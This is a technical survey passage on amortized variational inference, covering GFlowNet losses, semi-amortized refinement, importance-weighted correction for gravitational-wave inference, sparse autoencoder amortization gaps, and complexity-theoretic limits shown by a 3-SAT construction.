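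In another experiment, the task was to infer how far 50 digits had been rotated. The two networks differed only in their objective, and the one trained on forward KL also reached the lower reverse KL. Since maximizing the ELBO minimizes reverse KL, this suggests that the network trained on the ELBO was stuck in a local optimum. Zhang and colleagues, however, had found that training VAE encoders on reverse KL gave the better ELBO. The results may differ because McNamara and colleagues chose problems with many local optima, which suit their method.

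They list four situations in which the ELBO may still be preferable:

- The likelihood is close to bowl-shaped around the solution.
- A fast optimizer without random sampling is available.
- The model has parameters of its own to learn, since the ELBO can train both networks at once.
- There are few observations, so that amortization isn't worthwhile.

The third applies to every VAE.

### Trajectory balance and log-variance losses

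A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds z through a series of choices, such as adding one edge at a time to a graph. It aims to produce each z with a probability proportional to a reward. If the reward is p(x,z), that means sampling from the posterior. The trajectory balance loss for one path is

( log [ Z × P_F(path) / ( p(x,z) × P_B(path given z) ) ] )².

P_F is the probability that the network takes this path, and P_B is a distribution over the possible paths to z, which can be learned or fixed. If there is only one path to each z, as when q predicts diseases in a fixed order, P_B is 1 and we get the simpler formula in the first table. The loss is zero for every z only if q is the posterior and Z equals p(x), so a network that handles many inputs needs a different Z for each input. *VarGrad* (Richter, Boustati and colleagues, 2020) avoids the need for a separate Z with the log-variance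 loss, which replaces log Z with the average of log w. This loss has the same formula as the self-consistency loss used on real data.

Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022) prove in *GFlowNets and variational inference* that when the paths are sampled from the network itself, the average gradient of trajectory balance for P_F is exactly twice that of reverse KL over paths. The learned log Z only reduces the gradient's noise, much like the running average often subtracted when z is discrete. So with samples from q, trajectory balance, like reverse KL, leads to variances of 0.36 in the Gaussian example and can miss peaks.

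The advantage is that the samples can come from another distribution without importance weights. If the family is too small to contain the exact posterior, the choice of that distribution changes the minimizer. With samples from the exact posterior, the best variances in the Gaussian example are 1.64, larger than under any of the other objectives.

Whitammer and colleagues tested this on posteriors over small causal graphs, where they could enumerate every graph. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the exact posterior. This measure is symmetric and is zero for a perfect match.

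| Training | 3 nodes | 4 nodes | 5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, exploratory samples | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, own samples | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL, own samples | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL, exploratory samples with importance weights | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

When the network trains on its own samples, trajectory balance and reverse KL perform about equally well, as the theory predicts. Exploratory samples make trajectory balance hundreds of times more accurate. With reverse KL, these samples require importance weights, which add so much noise that the results get worse on the larger graphs. On a grid with four separate peaks, forward KL found all the peaks faster than trajectory balance but reproduced them less precisely.

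These networks each learned a single posterior, so the results show how well the objectives optimize but provide little evidence about amortization across inputs. The ranking is also disputed. *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) trained GFlowNets on both KL divergences and two other families, including Rényi's, and found that these divergences often outperformed the usual GFlowNet losses. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) connects the two approaches with a family of trajectory-balance losses based on different divergences, which can also be used to fine-tune language models.

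A low trajectory balance loss doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence unless the training samples cover the posterior. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) gives bounds that depend on the largest error on any path, but describes them as often impractical. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) replaces the largest error with the average loss δ, and bounds the sum of both KL divergences by a multiple of √δ if coverage is good enough.

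A simple version in which each z has only one path shows why coverage matters. Let h = log Z − log w be the error whose square is the loss. The sum of the KL divergences is the average of h over q minus its average over the posterior. If neither distribution gives any z more than C times its probability in the training samples, each average is at most √(Cδ) in absolute value, so the sum is at most 2√(Cδ).

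In the two-state example, q = (0.999, 0.001) had a loss of only 0.034 on its own samples. But C is 250, because the posterior gives the second value 250 times the probability that q does. The bound is therefore 5.8 nats, while the actual sum is 1.4 nats. If the samples were split equally between the two values, C would be only 2. However, we need to know the posterior to compute C.

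## How much accuracy does extra computation on each instance recover?

We can use the network's q as a starting point and do more computation for each input. Gradient steps on q can remove most of the amortization gap, but they don't change the variational gap of a fixed model. Importance weights and Markov chains can reduce both gaps. All of these methods can fail if the network's q misses part of the posterior.

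### Gradient steps from the network's output

In the Gaussian example with a correlation of 0.8, the network puts the mean of z₁ at 0.6 instead of 0, and the amortization gap is 0.50 nats. If we improve the two means by gradient ascent on the ELBO with a step size of 0.1, one step reduces this gap to 0.16 nats, five steps to 0.03, and twenty to 0.005. The variational gap stays at 0.51 nats because q still treats the coordinates as independent.

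The gap falls quickly at first because most of it comes from error across the narrow direction of the posterior, and each step halves that error. But each step removes only 6% of the error along the long direction. After five steps, the means are 0.23 and 0.22. The ELBO is much higher, but the mean of z₂, which was correct before these steps, is now wrong.

In Cremer and colleagues' experiments, the amortization gap for a fixed decoder, which is the amount a long search can recover, ranged from 1.3 nats per image on MNIST to 37 on 3-bit CIFAR. Krishnan, Liang and Hoffman (2017) found in *On the challenges of learning with inference networks on sparse, high-dimensional data* that refining q during training helped more on data with many zeros, such as word counts, than on black-and-white MNIST.

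*ELPAC* (2026) applies refinement to a model of disease progression while holding its shared parameters fixed. Refinement improved the estimated disease stage at every number of steps tested, from 1 to 50 per patient. The estimated disease subtype hardly changed, but the model already sums over the subtypes exactly.

How many steps we need depends on the problem. *Memory-Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization* (2026) concludes that, for convex problems, the problem's structure determines how well stored solutions can replace computation on each instance.

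### Training through the refinement steps

If we plan to refine every output, the encoder only needs to provide a good start. Krishnan and colleagues update the decoder using the refined q but still train the encoder on the ELBO of its unrefined output. Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, instead train both networks on the ELBO after refinement. For each input x, a simplified version of their algorithm works as follows:

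1. The encoder maps x to starting parameters λ₀.
2. Take K gradient steps, λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + α ∇ELBO(λₖ), where α is the step size.
3. Compute the ELBO at λ_K and its gradient g with respect to λ_K.
4. Go back through the steps from last to first, each time replacing g with g + αHg, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the ELBO at λₖ. At the end, g is the gradient with respect to λ₀.
5. Use g to update the encoder. Update the decoder too, including its effect on the refinement steps.

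The fourth step is the chain rule. If we change λₖ by a small amount δ, its gradient changes by Hδ, so λₖ₊₁ changes by δ + αHδ. The algorithm never needs the whole matrix H, because it can estimate the product from two gradients:

Hg ≈ [ ∇ELBO(λ + εg) − ∇ELBO(λ) ] / ε, with ε = 0.00001.

Both gradients have to use the same random noise, or the noise would swamp such a small difference.

In the Gaussian example, each backward step halves the part of g that points across the posterior and reduces the part that points along the posterior by 6%. After five steps, 3% of the part across and 75% of the part along remain. The encoder therefore learns mainly to avoid the errors that refinement is slow to correct. But Kim and colleagues found that without a limit on the size of the gradients, the model relied too much on refinement and the encoder's starting points became poor.

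The backward pass needs at least one additional gradient evaluation per refinement step, so training with K = 20 steps takes about 40 gradient evaluations per input, compared with one for an ordinary VAE.

Kim and colleagues first tested the method on a fixed model that generates sequences of five symbols from a two-dimensional code. They estimated the average of −log p(x) at 19.63 nats. The negative ELBO was 21.77 for an ordinary encoder, 22.33 for 20 steps from a random start, and 20.13 for the semi-amortized method. The semi-amortized method thus reduced the ordinary encoder's inference gap from 2.14 nats to 0.50. Both used the same model and variational family, so at least 1.64 of the 2.14 nats were amortization gap.

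They then used questions and answers from Yahoo to train language models with a code. The table shows the negative ELBO per text, or the exact loss for the model without a code.

| Training method | Loss (nats) | KL of q from prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without a code | 329.1 | – |
| Ordinary VAE | 330.2 | 0.01 |
| 20 steps from a random start | 330.8 | 0.41 |
| Encoder plus 20 steps, encoder trained on its own ELBO | 330.5 | 7.80 |
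| Encoder plus 20 steps, trained end to end | 327.5 | 7.19 |

Only end-to-end training beat the language model that had no code, by 1.6 nats on texts of about 80 words. When Kim and colleagues turned off refinement at test time, the loss rose by about 2 nats (converted from their perplexities), but the model still used its code. Running 40 steps per text on the ordinary VAE, from a random start, recovered only about half a nat.

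That half nat is weak evidence about refinement in general, though, because the ordinary VAE has collapsed and leaves almost no gap to recover. On OMNIGLOT images, where the decoder was also autoregressive, the full semi-amortized method improved the ELBO by only 0.4 nats.

### Reusing the intermediate samples

Each refinement step draws a sample zᵢ from the current qᵢ, which gives an importance weight wᵢ. Ordinary refinement uses only the last weight to train the decoder. In buffered stochastic variational inference, Shu and colleagues keep all of them and train the decoder on

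log( π₀w₀ + π₁w₁ + … + πₖwₖ ),

where the π's are fixed or learned and add up to 1. The samples aren't independent, because each qᵢ depends on earlier samples. But given those earlier samples, each weight still averages p(x), so the objective is a lower bound on log p(x), like the importance-weighted bound.

Updating the decoder with the whole sum requires a gradient for every sample. Using only one sample, chosen with probability proportional to πᵢwᵢ, gives the same gradient on average and takes no longer than ordinary refinement.

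The table shows estimates of log p(x) on test images after training with about ten samples per image. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, used here in grayscale.

| Training method | OMNIGLOT | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | −89.83 | −2202.90 | −1733.86 |
| Importance-weighted bound | −89.02 | −2148.67 | −1705.28 |
| Refinement | −89.65 | −2074.43 | −1710.15 |
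| Refinement with buffered weights | −88.80 | −2059.62 | −1699.44 |

Shu and colleagues computed all of these estimates with 500 refinement steps per image, so the differences mostly reflect how good the decoders are. On SVHN, training with refinement improved the decoder by 128 nats. On the other two datasets, training with refinement alone did worse than training with the importance-weighted bound and no refinement. Combining refinement with the importance-weighted bound gave the best results on all three datasets.

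The better decoder can also have a larger variational gap. On OMNIGLOT, the estimate of log p(x) exceeds the ELBO reached after 500 steps by 0.05 nats for the ordinary VAE and by 1.44 nats for the buffered method. This fits the earlier finding that decoders adapt to a weak q, since the buffered method pushes the decoder less toward Gaussian posteriors.

### Learning the update rule

Gradient ascent is slow in the Gaussian example because one step size has to work for both the narrow and the long direction of the posterior. If we multiplied the gradient by the posterior's covariance matrix instead of by 0.1, a single step would move both means to exactly zero. We don't know this matrix for a new input, but a network might learn a good substitute from many inputs.

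Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, train such a network. *Predictive Coding, Variational Autoencoders, and Biological Connections* (2020) gives the update as

λ ← f( λ, ∇ELBO(λ); φ ).

The network f takes the current parameters λ and the gradient, and outputs new parameters. Ordinary gradient ascent is the special case where f adds a fixed multiple of the gradient to λ. Each update still requires a forward and backward pass through the decoder, so the method saves computation by needing fewer updates. Like gradient refinement, learned updates reduce the amortization gap and leave q in the same family.

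*Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) adapts the encoder to each input and outputs q in a single forward pass instead of repeated passes.

### Wasted bits in image compression

In neural image compression, the sender's encoder converts an image to a code, rounds the code to integers, and stores these in a file. The receiver's decoder reconstructs the image. Training minimizes

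file size in bits + λ × squared error of the reconstruction,

where λ is now a constant that sets the balance between the two. With noise in place of rounding, this objective is a negative ELBO. An amortization gap therefore means a larger file, a worse reconstruction, or both. A gap of 100 nats is equivalent to 144 bits.

Refinement suits this application because it changes only the sender's work. The decoder stays the same, and the receiver can open the file just as quickly.

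In *Improving Inference for Neural Image Compression*, Yang, Bamler and Mandt (2020) took an existing compression model and refined each image's code by gradient descent. Because a code that is optimal before rounding may be poor afterwards, they also rounded each number up or down at random during the search, with probabilities that gradually approached 0 or 1, so that the search ended at a good set of integers. Finally, they added "bits-back coding", which hides additional information in the choice of some of the code's values.

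On average, the full method made files over 15% smaller at the same quality on one standard set of photographs and 20% smaller on another. Refinement and the new rounding method contributed about equally, and bits-back coding contributed less. Refinement alone therefore probably reduced file size by 5% to 8% on the first set.

Amortization can also waste bits elsewhere. The sender compresses the integers using a table of their probabilities. *Reducing The Amortization Gap of Entropy Bottleneck In End-to-End Image Compression* (2022) points out that a table learned for all images is rarely the best for any particular image. Replacing it with the integers' actual frequencies in that image removes this gap, but the receiver needs the same table, and sending it takes bits.

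### Importance weights for gravitational waves

Importance resampling corrects the samples drawn from the network's q without changing q. We compute each sample's importance weight w, then draw from the samples again with probabilities proportional to their weights. With enough samples, the new draws approximately follow the exact posterior, even if the posterior isn't in the variational family. Resampling therefore reduces both gaps if q covers the posterior and we can evaluate the likelihood.

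The price is that unequal weights make many samples nearly useless. The usual measure of this is the sample efficiency,

ε = (Σ wᵢ)² / ( n Σ wᵢ² ),

so that n weighted samples are worth about εn samples from the exact posterior. As n grows, ε approaches 1 / (1 + variance of w/p(x)). In the Gaussian example, the best independent q under forward KL has an efficiency of 36%, and resampling restores the missing correlation. Under reverse KL, the variance is infinite and the efficiency falls towards zero. Efficiency also tends to fall with dimension. If q has an efficiency of 90% in each of 15 independent coordinates, the overall efficiency is 21%, and with 50 coordinates it is 0.5%.

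Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, used this method to infer 15 parameters of merging black holes, such as their masses and position in the sky. They trained a normalizing flow on simulated signals with forward KL. One parameter, the phase of the wave, was too difficult for the network to infer, and the network often returned the prior for it. So for each sample, they computed the phase's distribution from the likelihood on a grid of 5,001 points.

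For one of the two events compared, the network's posterior visibly differed from that of a standard Markov chain sampler. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between their one-parameter posteriors was 0.0090 nats. Importance weighting reduced it to 0.0007, slightly less than the 0.0011 for a second standard method.

Dax and colleagues then analyzed 42 events with two models of the gravitational wave and 100,000 samples per event. The median efficiency was 10.9% with the faster model and 4.4% with the slower one, so a typical event had thousands of effective samples. With the slower model, the correction took about 10 hours per event on 64 processor cores. They estimate that a standard sampler would take several months.

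Low efficiency also identified cases that needed a closer look. The efficiency was 0.4% or less with both models for one event with a known disturbance in the detector data. It fell to about 0.001%, or one effective sample in 100,000, when the network was given a disturbance without any signal. It was about 0.01% for inputs deliberately altered to mislead the network.

The average weight also estimates p(x). At an efficiency of 10.9%, 100,000 samples determine log p(x) to within about 0.009 nats, which would be precise enough to measure very small inference gaps. But the estimate is too low if q misses part of the posterior. On the two test events, a standard method gave values 0.09 and 0.15 nats higher, with an uncertainty of about 0.1. Dax and colleagues repeated the calculation for one event with a new q fitted to the standard method's samples and again got the lower value, though they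 note that this test isn't fully independent.

Merging neutron stars produce longer signals, and Dax and colleagues expected these to require better data compression. *Real-time gravitational-wave inference for binary neutron stars using machine learning* (2024) addresses that problem.

### Choosing a method for each dataset

If most of the network's answers are good enough, we can save the slow methods for the rest. Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, a group that includes Marvin Schmitt, propose a procedure with three steps for each observed dataset:

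1. Compare a summary of the dataset with summaries of the training data. If its distance from their average is within the range of 95% of the training data, accept the network's samples.
2. Otherwise, compute importance weights and smooth the largest ones by fitting a Pareto distribution to them. The fit includes a number k̂ that measures how heavy the tail of the weights is. If k̂ is at most 0.7, accept the weighted samples.
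3. Otherwise, run 2,048 short Markov chains, starting from the network's samples. Accept the result if the chains agree with each other closely enough.

The workflow was tested on four problems: an extreme-value problem, with test data from a prior twice as wide as the one used in training; a regression with yes-or-no outcomes; perception experiments with mice; and a model of human decisions fitted to data from 15,000 people. The last two columns of the table compare the workflow's total time, including training, with the estimated time to run Markov chains on every dataset.

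| Problem | Datasets | Accepted in step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Unresolved | Time (min) | Chains only (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 | 15 | 85 |
| Regression | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 | 5 | 688 |
| Mouse perception | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 | 37 | 2,217 |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 | 659 | 11,594 |

The workflow was between 5 and over 120 times faster than running MCMC chains on every dataset. A few difficult datasets can still take up most of the time. In the decision model, fewer than 5% of the datasets reached step 3, but they accounted for 80% of the total time.

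Importance weighting corrected q for most of the rejected datasets, but it can't do so when q is too far from the true posterior. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) applied the same smoothed weights to data from individual participants in an experiment. The weights corrected a slight bias for some participants, but for two others the network's posterior was too far from the true one for the weights to correct.

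Samples from a rejected q can still be useful starting points for Markov chains. For each problem, Li and colleagues tested this on 20 datasets that had failed both of the first two steps. On the extreme-value and decision problems, chains that started from the network's samples converged faster than chains that started from random points. The starting point made no difference on the regression. On the mouse data, random starts were faster at first, but both kinds of chain reached the threshold at about the same time. Like importance weights, the chains can remove both gaps, because they sample from the posterior itself.

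The first step is the weakest part of the workflow because it checks whether a dataset is typical of the training data, not whether q is accurate. Samples accepted at this step were less accurate than those from later steps, and some typical datasets had poor posterior estimates. Li and colleagues recommend applying step 2 to every dataset when accuracy is important. Judging by their timings, this would take about 8 minutes for the regression and 8 hours for the decision model, compared with more than 190 hours to run chains on all of the decision model's datasets. Given these times, step 2 seems worth making the default for any serious use.

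### When the start misses a peak

Consider again the posterior with two equal peaks at −5 and 5, each with variance 1. Suppose the network outputs a Gaussian that fits the peak at 5 and misses the other. All of the methods then fail, and their usual checks don't reveal it:

- Gradient refinement has nothing to improve, because q is already at a local optimum of the ELBO.
- With 100,000 samples, importance sampling has a 97% chance of drawing none below zero. The weights are almost identical, so the efficiency is close to 100%, while the estimate of p(x) is only half of the correct value.
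- Markov chains all start at the same peak. To reach the other one, they have to cross a region where the density is less than 1/100,000 of its height at the peaks. The chains agree with each other, so the convergence check passes.

Now suppose the network was trained with forward KL and outputs the broad Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 26. This Gaussian is a poor approximation to the posterior but a good proposal for importance sampling, with an efficiency of 34%. Markov chains started at draws from it would begin near both peaks. If one peak had more probability than the other, the chains might still split between them in the wrong proportions, but the convergence check might then detect that the chains disagree.

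Starting from the broader approximation doesn't help gradient refinement. Refinement reduces the standard deviation from 5.1 to 4.2, then stops at another local optimum, still 3.3 nats from the posterior. A search that escaped this optimum would end at one of the two peaks, where the ELBO is much better but the approximation misses half of the posterior.

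## Which posteriors can no single network compute?

Some amortization gaps remain no matter how long we train the network. A network can't output the best q if its input lacks the necessary information, or if its architecture is too small to compute it. We can add inputs and layers, but for some models no network of reasonable size would be accurate on every input.

### When one shared function is enough

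Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, ask when a shared function can do as well as separate fits. Their model has N observations xₙ, each with its own latent variable zₙ, and shared parameters θ, which also have a posterior. Factorized inference fits a separate q to each zₙ, whereas amortized inference uses one function f to compute the parameters of each q from xₙ. The two give the same result only if f(xₙ) equals the parameters of the best q for zₙ for every n. No such f exists if two observations are identical but need different q's.

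They prove that a suitable f always exists if the model has the form

p(θ) × p(z₁) p(x₁|z₁,θ) × … × p(z_N) p(x_N|z_N,θ).

VAEs have this form. In such a model, the other observations influence the best q for zₙ only through the information they provide about θ, and that influence is the same for every n. Apart from cases with special symmetries, no other pattern of dependencies guarantees a suitable f.

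Suppose xₙ = θ + zₙ + noise, where zₙ and the noise both have variance 1 and θ has a flat prior. The best q for zₙ then has mean (xₙ − x̄)/2, where x̄ is the average of the data, and the same variance for every n. For the data 1, 2 and 3, the function f(x) = x/2 − 1 gives all three means. The shared function needs only a slope, an intercept and a variance, however many observations there are. When Margossian and Blei fitted 10,000 observations from a model of this kind, the shared function reached the same ELBO as separate fits in about a tenth of the iterations.

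But the intercept depends on x̄, so this f is correct for only one dataset. For the data 11, 12 and 13, the correct function is x/2 − 6, and using f would put the first latent variable at 4.5 instead of −0.5. A network used for many datasets therefore needs x̄, or the whole dataset, as an additional input.

The network also has to be large enough to represent f. In Margossian and Blei's experiments, the network needed at least 4 units in each of two hidden layers for a nonlinear version of the example, and at least 64 for a model of 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images whose posterior also covered the decoder's 57,232 weights.

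### A chain of hidden states

In a hidden Markov model, each latent state depends on the previous one, so the guarantee no longer applies. Margossian and Blei prove that for some of these models no suitable f exists, even if f takes as input any part of the sequence short of the whole.

For example, suppose a hidden switch is on or off and stays as it is with probability 90% at each step. Half of the observations reveal its state, and the other half are blank. The probability that the switch is on at a blank is 99% if the observations just before and after it are both "on", and 1% if they are both "off". A function whose only input is the blank has to return the same probability in both cases.

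Reading the neighboring observations solves this case, but not longer runs of blanks. In the middle of a run of 41 blanks, the best factorized q gives 99% for "on" if the observations at both ends are "on", and 1% if both are "off". If a network reads only 20 positions in each direction, its input is all blanks in both cases, so it can't produce both answers.

In this example, though, matching the separate fits would make the network less accurate about the middle state. The exact probability of "on" in the middle of the run is only 51% in the first case and 49% in the second, because the switch could have changed at any of the 21 steps on either side. The factorized q is overconfident because it ignores the dependence between neighboring states. A network whose input excludes the ends and that outputs 50% has a lower ELBO, but its probability for this state is within about one percentage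 point of the exact value in both cases.

A network that reads the whole sequence does not have this limitation. For a chain with known parameters, the exact probability of each state is easy to calculate and takes only one pass through the data in each direction. Like Young's network that received only averages, the windowed network fails because it lacks information.

### One-layer encoders for sparse codes

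Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers use to interpret language models, have an encoder that receives all the relevant information but is too simple to use it. SAEs treat a model's internal activations, a vector y with M entries, as a weighted sum of N feature directions, where N is greater than M and at most K of the weights are nonzero at once. The encoder's task is to recover the N weights, called the sparse code, from y.

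Classical sparse coding searches, for each y, for the code that minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the code's weights. This amounts to finding the most probable code under a prior that favors small weights. An SAE replaces the search with one linear layer and a simple nonlinearity, usually a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes SAEs as amortized sparse inference. An SAE outputs a single code instead of a distribution, so researchers measure its amortization gap by the quality of the code and not in nats.

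O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this gap can't be zero if K is at least 2, even when y contains enough information to recover every code. The proof assumes that a perfect encoder exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Take N codes, each with a different single active feature. Before the ReLU, the encoder must produce the correct value at the active feature's position and zero or less everywhere else.
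2. Add two of these codes together. The encoder is linear up to the ReLU, so the values before the ReLU add up too. The value at the first feature's position has to stay the same, so the second code must contribute exactly zero there.
3. Repeating this for all pairs shows that each of the N codes produces a vector with a single nonzero entry, in a different position each time. Together these vectors span N dimensions.
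4. But the vectors are a linear function of y, which has only M dimensions, and M is less than N.

One example has three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with weights that can't be negative. The encoder computes the dot product of y with each direction. For the code (1, 0, 0), it gets (1, −½, −½), which the ReLU turns into the correct code. For (1, 1, 0), it gets (½, ½, −1) and outputs (½, ½, 0), so it finds the right features at half their strength. A search over codes with at most two active features would find (1, 1, 0).

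The theorem shows that no one-layer encoder can exactly recover every possible code, which is a weak claim in practice. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier findings that one-layer encoders can recover most codes drawn from a random distribution if the encoders' weights start close to the true directions. The theorem also doesn't apply to encoders with more layers or repeated refinement steps.

The gap was measured on artificial data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features, using the correlation between true and recovered codes. Given the true directions, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and a search that started from the SAE's codes scored highest. This comparison isolates the gap best, because only the inference method differs. When the methods also had to learn the directions, the hidden layer gave only a slight advantage in recovering the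 codes, while sparse coding with a search for each input scored over 10% higher than the rest.

They then trained three methods on activations from GPT-2, a small language model. They scored interpretability by having one instance of GPT-4o write an explanation of each feature and another use that explanation to predict which examples activate the feature.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Active features per activation | Features that never activate | Median interpretability score |
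|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 36 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Encoder with a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Search for each input | 0.070 | 19 (ignoring tiny values) | none | about 0.6 |

The hidden layer made features much easier to explain, but a smaller amortization gap may not be the reason. Each method learned its own features, and the search, which uses no encoder, scored no better than the SAE. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they hadn't tuned the search well. The GPT-2 results are a good reason to try richer encoders, but the artificial data are better evidence about the gap.

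### Hardness of inference in general

The SAE theorem does not apply to deeper encoders, which leaves open whether a large enough neural network can compute every posterior. Complexity theorists have studied this question for Bayesian networks, models such as QMR-DT in which each variable has a table of probabilities given the variables that directly influence it.

Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, summarizes the main results. Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. If an algorithm could do it in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some power of the input size, we could use it to solve every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. No one has found such an algorithm, and most experts think none exists. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a conditional probability is also NP-hard,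 whether we limit the absolute or the relative error. Under a similar assumption, randomized algorithms can't do this in polynomial time either.

*The Good Old Davis-Putnam Procedure Helps Counting Models* (2011) describes how, in 1996, Roth reduced counting the solutions of a logical formula to computing the probability of one variable in a Bayesian network. Counting solutions is probably much harder than deciding whether one exists.

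In *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, Dagum and Chavez (1993) point out a related problem with simulation. The number of samples it needs is finite only if the probability being estimated isn't zero, and deciding whether it is zero is itself NP-hard.

However, these results apply to algorithms that receive the Bayesian network as part of their input. An inference network is trained for one model, and its training could use any amount of computation. To cover amortized inference, we need a fixed model in which different observations encode the different hard problems.

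### A 3-SAT formula as an observation

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses about n bits. Each clause contains three of the bits, as in "z₁ is true, or z₂ is false, or z₅ is true". The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of the bits makes every clause true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-hard.

For each n, we can build one model that covers all formulas:

- The latent bits z₁, …, zₙ are independent and uniform.
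- One more latent bit y equals 1 with prior probability 2^(−2n).
- Each possible clause has a switch, which we observe. The clauses that are switched on make up the formula.
- We also observe one evidence bit, which is true if and only if z satisfies the formula or y = 1.

With n = 20, there are 9,120 switches. The number of possible clauses grows only as n³, so the model stays manageable for larger n.

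Now suppose the evidence bit is true, and let m be the number of assignments that satisfy the formula. Given the switches,

```
P(evidence true, y = 1) = 2^(−2n)
P(evidence true, y = 0) = (1 − 2^(−2n)) × m / 2^n
```

and Bayes' rule gives

P(y = 1 | switches, evidence true) = 1 / ( 1 + m (2^n − 2^(−n)) ).

The posterior probability of y = 1 is exactly 1 if the formula is unsatisfiable (m = 0) and below 2^(−n) if it is satisfiable (m ≥ 1). With n = 3, there are eight possible clauses, and each rules out one of the eight assignments. If seven clauses are on, one assignment remains and the posterior is 11%. Switching on the eighth raises it to 100%. With n = 20, ruling out the last remaining assignment raises the posterior from less than one in a million to 100%.

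Suppose that for every n, a network of polynomial size could compute this probability with an error of at most 0.49 on every input. For an unsatisfiable formula, it would output at least 0.51. For a satisfiable one, it would output at most 0.49 + 2^(−n), which is less than 0.51 once n is 6 or more. We could then decide any 3-SAT formula by setting its switches and checking whether the output reaches 0.51. (Any fixed error limit below ½ works in the same way for large enough n.)

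Such networks would put NP inside P/poly, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length. Karp and Lipton proved in 1980 that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard problem classes, to its second level. Most complexity theorists consider such a collapse very unlikely.

P/poly places no limit on the computation used to find the circuit, so a network of polynomial size would fail on some inputs even if we trained it indefinitely. Adding a polynomial number of gradient steps, importance samples or Markov chain moves afterwards wouldn't help, because the whole procedure would still fit into a circuit of polynomial size. The only advantage of per-instance search here is that it can run for an exponentially long time on a hard input.

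A richer variational family wouldn't help either. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the posterior has y = 1 and uniform, independent z's, so a family of independent bits contains it. If exactly one assignment satisfies the formula, the best q in that family is within about 2^(−n) nats of the posterior. In both cases, the variational gap is negligible, so any substantial error is due to the amortization gap.

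### What the worst case leaves open

The derivation shows only that the network fails on some inputs, and in this model those inputs can be extremely rare. The evidence bit can be true for an unsatisfiable formula only if y = 1. With n = 20, this happens in fewer than one in a trillion simulations. A network that always answers "y is 0" would be almost perfect on average, and we would never see it fail in training. The argument is also about growing n, so it doesn't tell us how large a network we need for a model of a given size.

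The construction also depends on the evidence bit always being correct. If the bit is wrong 1% of the time, the posterior probability of y = 1 is below one in ten billion for n = 20 whether or not the formula is satisfiable, so the network no longer has to determine satisfiability. More generally, Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, state that approximate inference is NP-hard for Bayesian networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. As Huggins explains, they also give a fast randomized algorithm for networks without such extremes. It works if changing a variable's direct causes never changes the probability of any of its values by more than a polynomial factor.

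Noise in single observations isn't always enough to make inference easy, though, because many weak observations can together rule out nearly everything, as a few certain ones do. If seven independent readings of the evidence bit, each with a 1% error rate, all come out true, the posterior is back to 99% for an unsatisfiable formula and about one in a million for a formula with one solution.

Exact inference can also be tractable when the model has a simple structure. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) explains that exact inference takes time linear in the size of the network but exponential in its treewidth. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from a tree. For a Bayesian network, we measure it after connecting all variables that directly influence the same variable and ignoring the direction of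 the arrows. A hidden Markov chain has a treewidth of 1, which is why two passes are enough. If a finding has 50 possible causes, these all become connected to each other, and the treewidth is at least 50.

They also prove a converse under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT takes exponential time. If the hypothesis holds, no algorithm can handle arbitrary networks of unbounded treewidth in polynomial time. Their proof turns constraint problems into Bayesian networks with nearly the same treewidth, so a fast enough inference algorithm would solve those problems faster than the hypothesis allows. Special cases can still be easy for other reasons, as with the negative findings in QMR-DT.

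Low treewidth is also not sufficient for fast exact inference if single variables can take many values. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) lists a limit on the number of values as a second condition, and notes that less is known about which conditions make approximation fast. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) classifies the difficulty of inference by the number of variables and places it in a class that probably has no generally fast algorithms, so having few variables does not by itself make inference easy.

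### Posteriors that are hard on typical inputs

The 3-SAT model does not rule out high average accuracy, but some other models do. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) constructs models in which inference fails on typical inputs. The construction relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute, but no polynomial-time algorithm can invert them on more than a negligible fraction of inputs. Cryptography depends on the existence of such functions.

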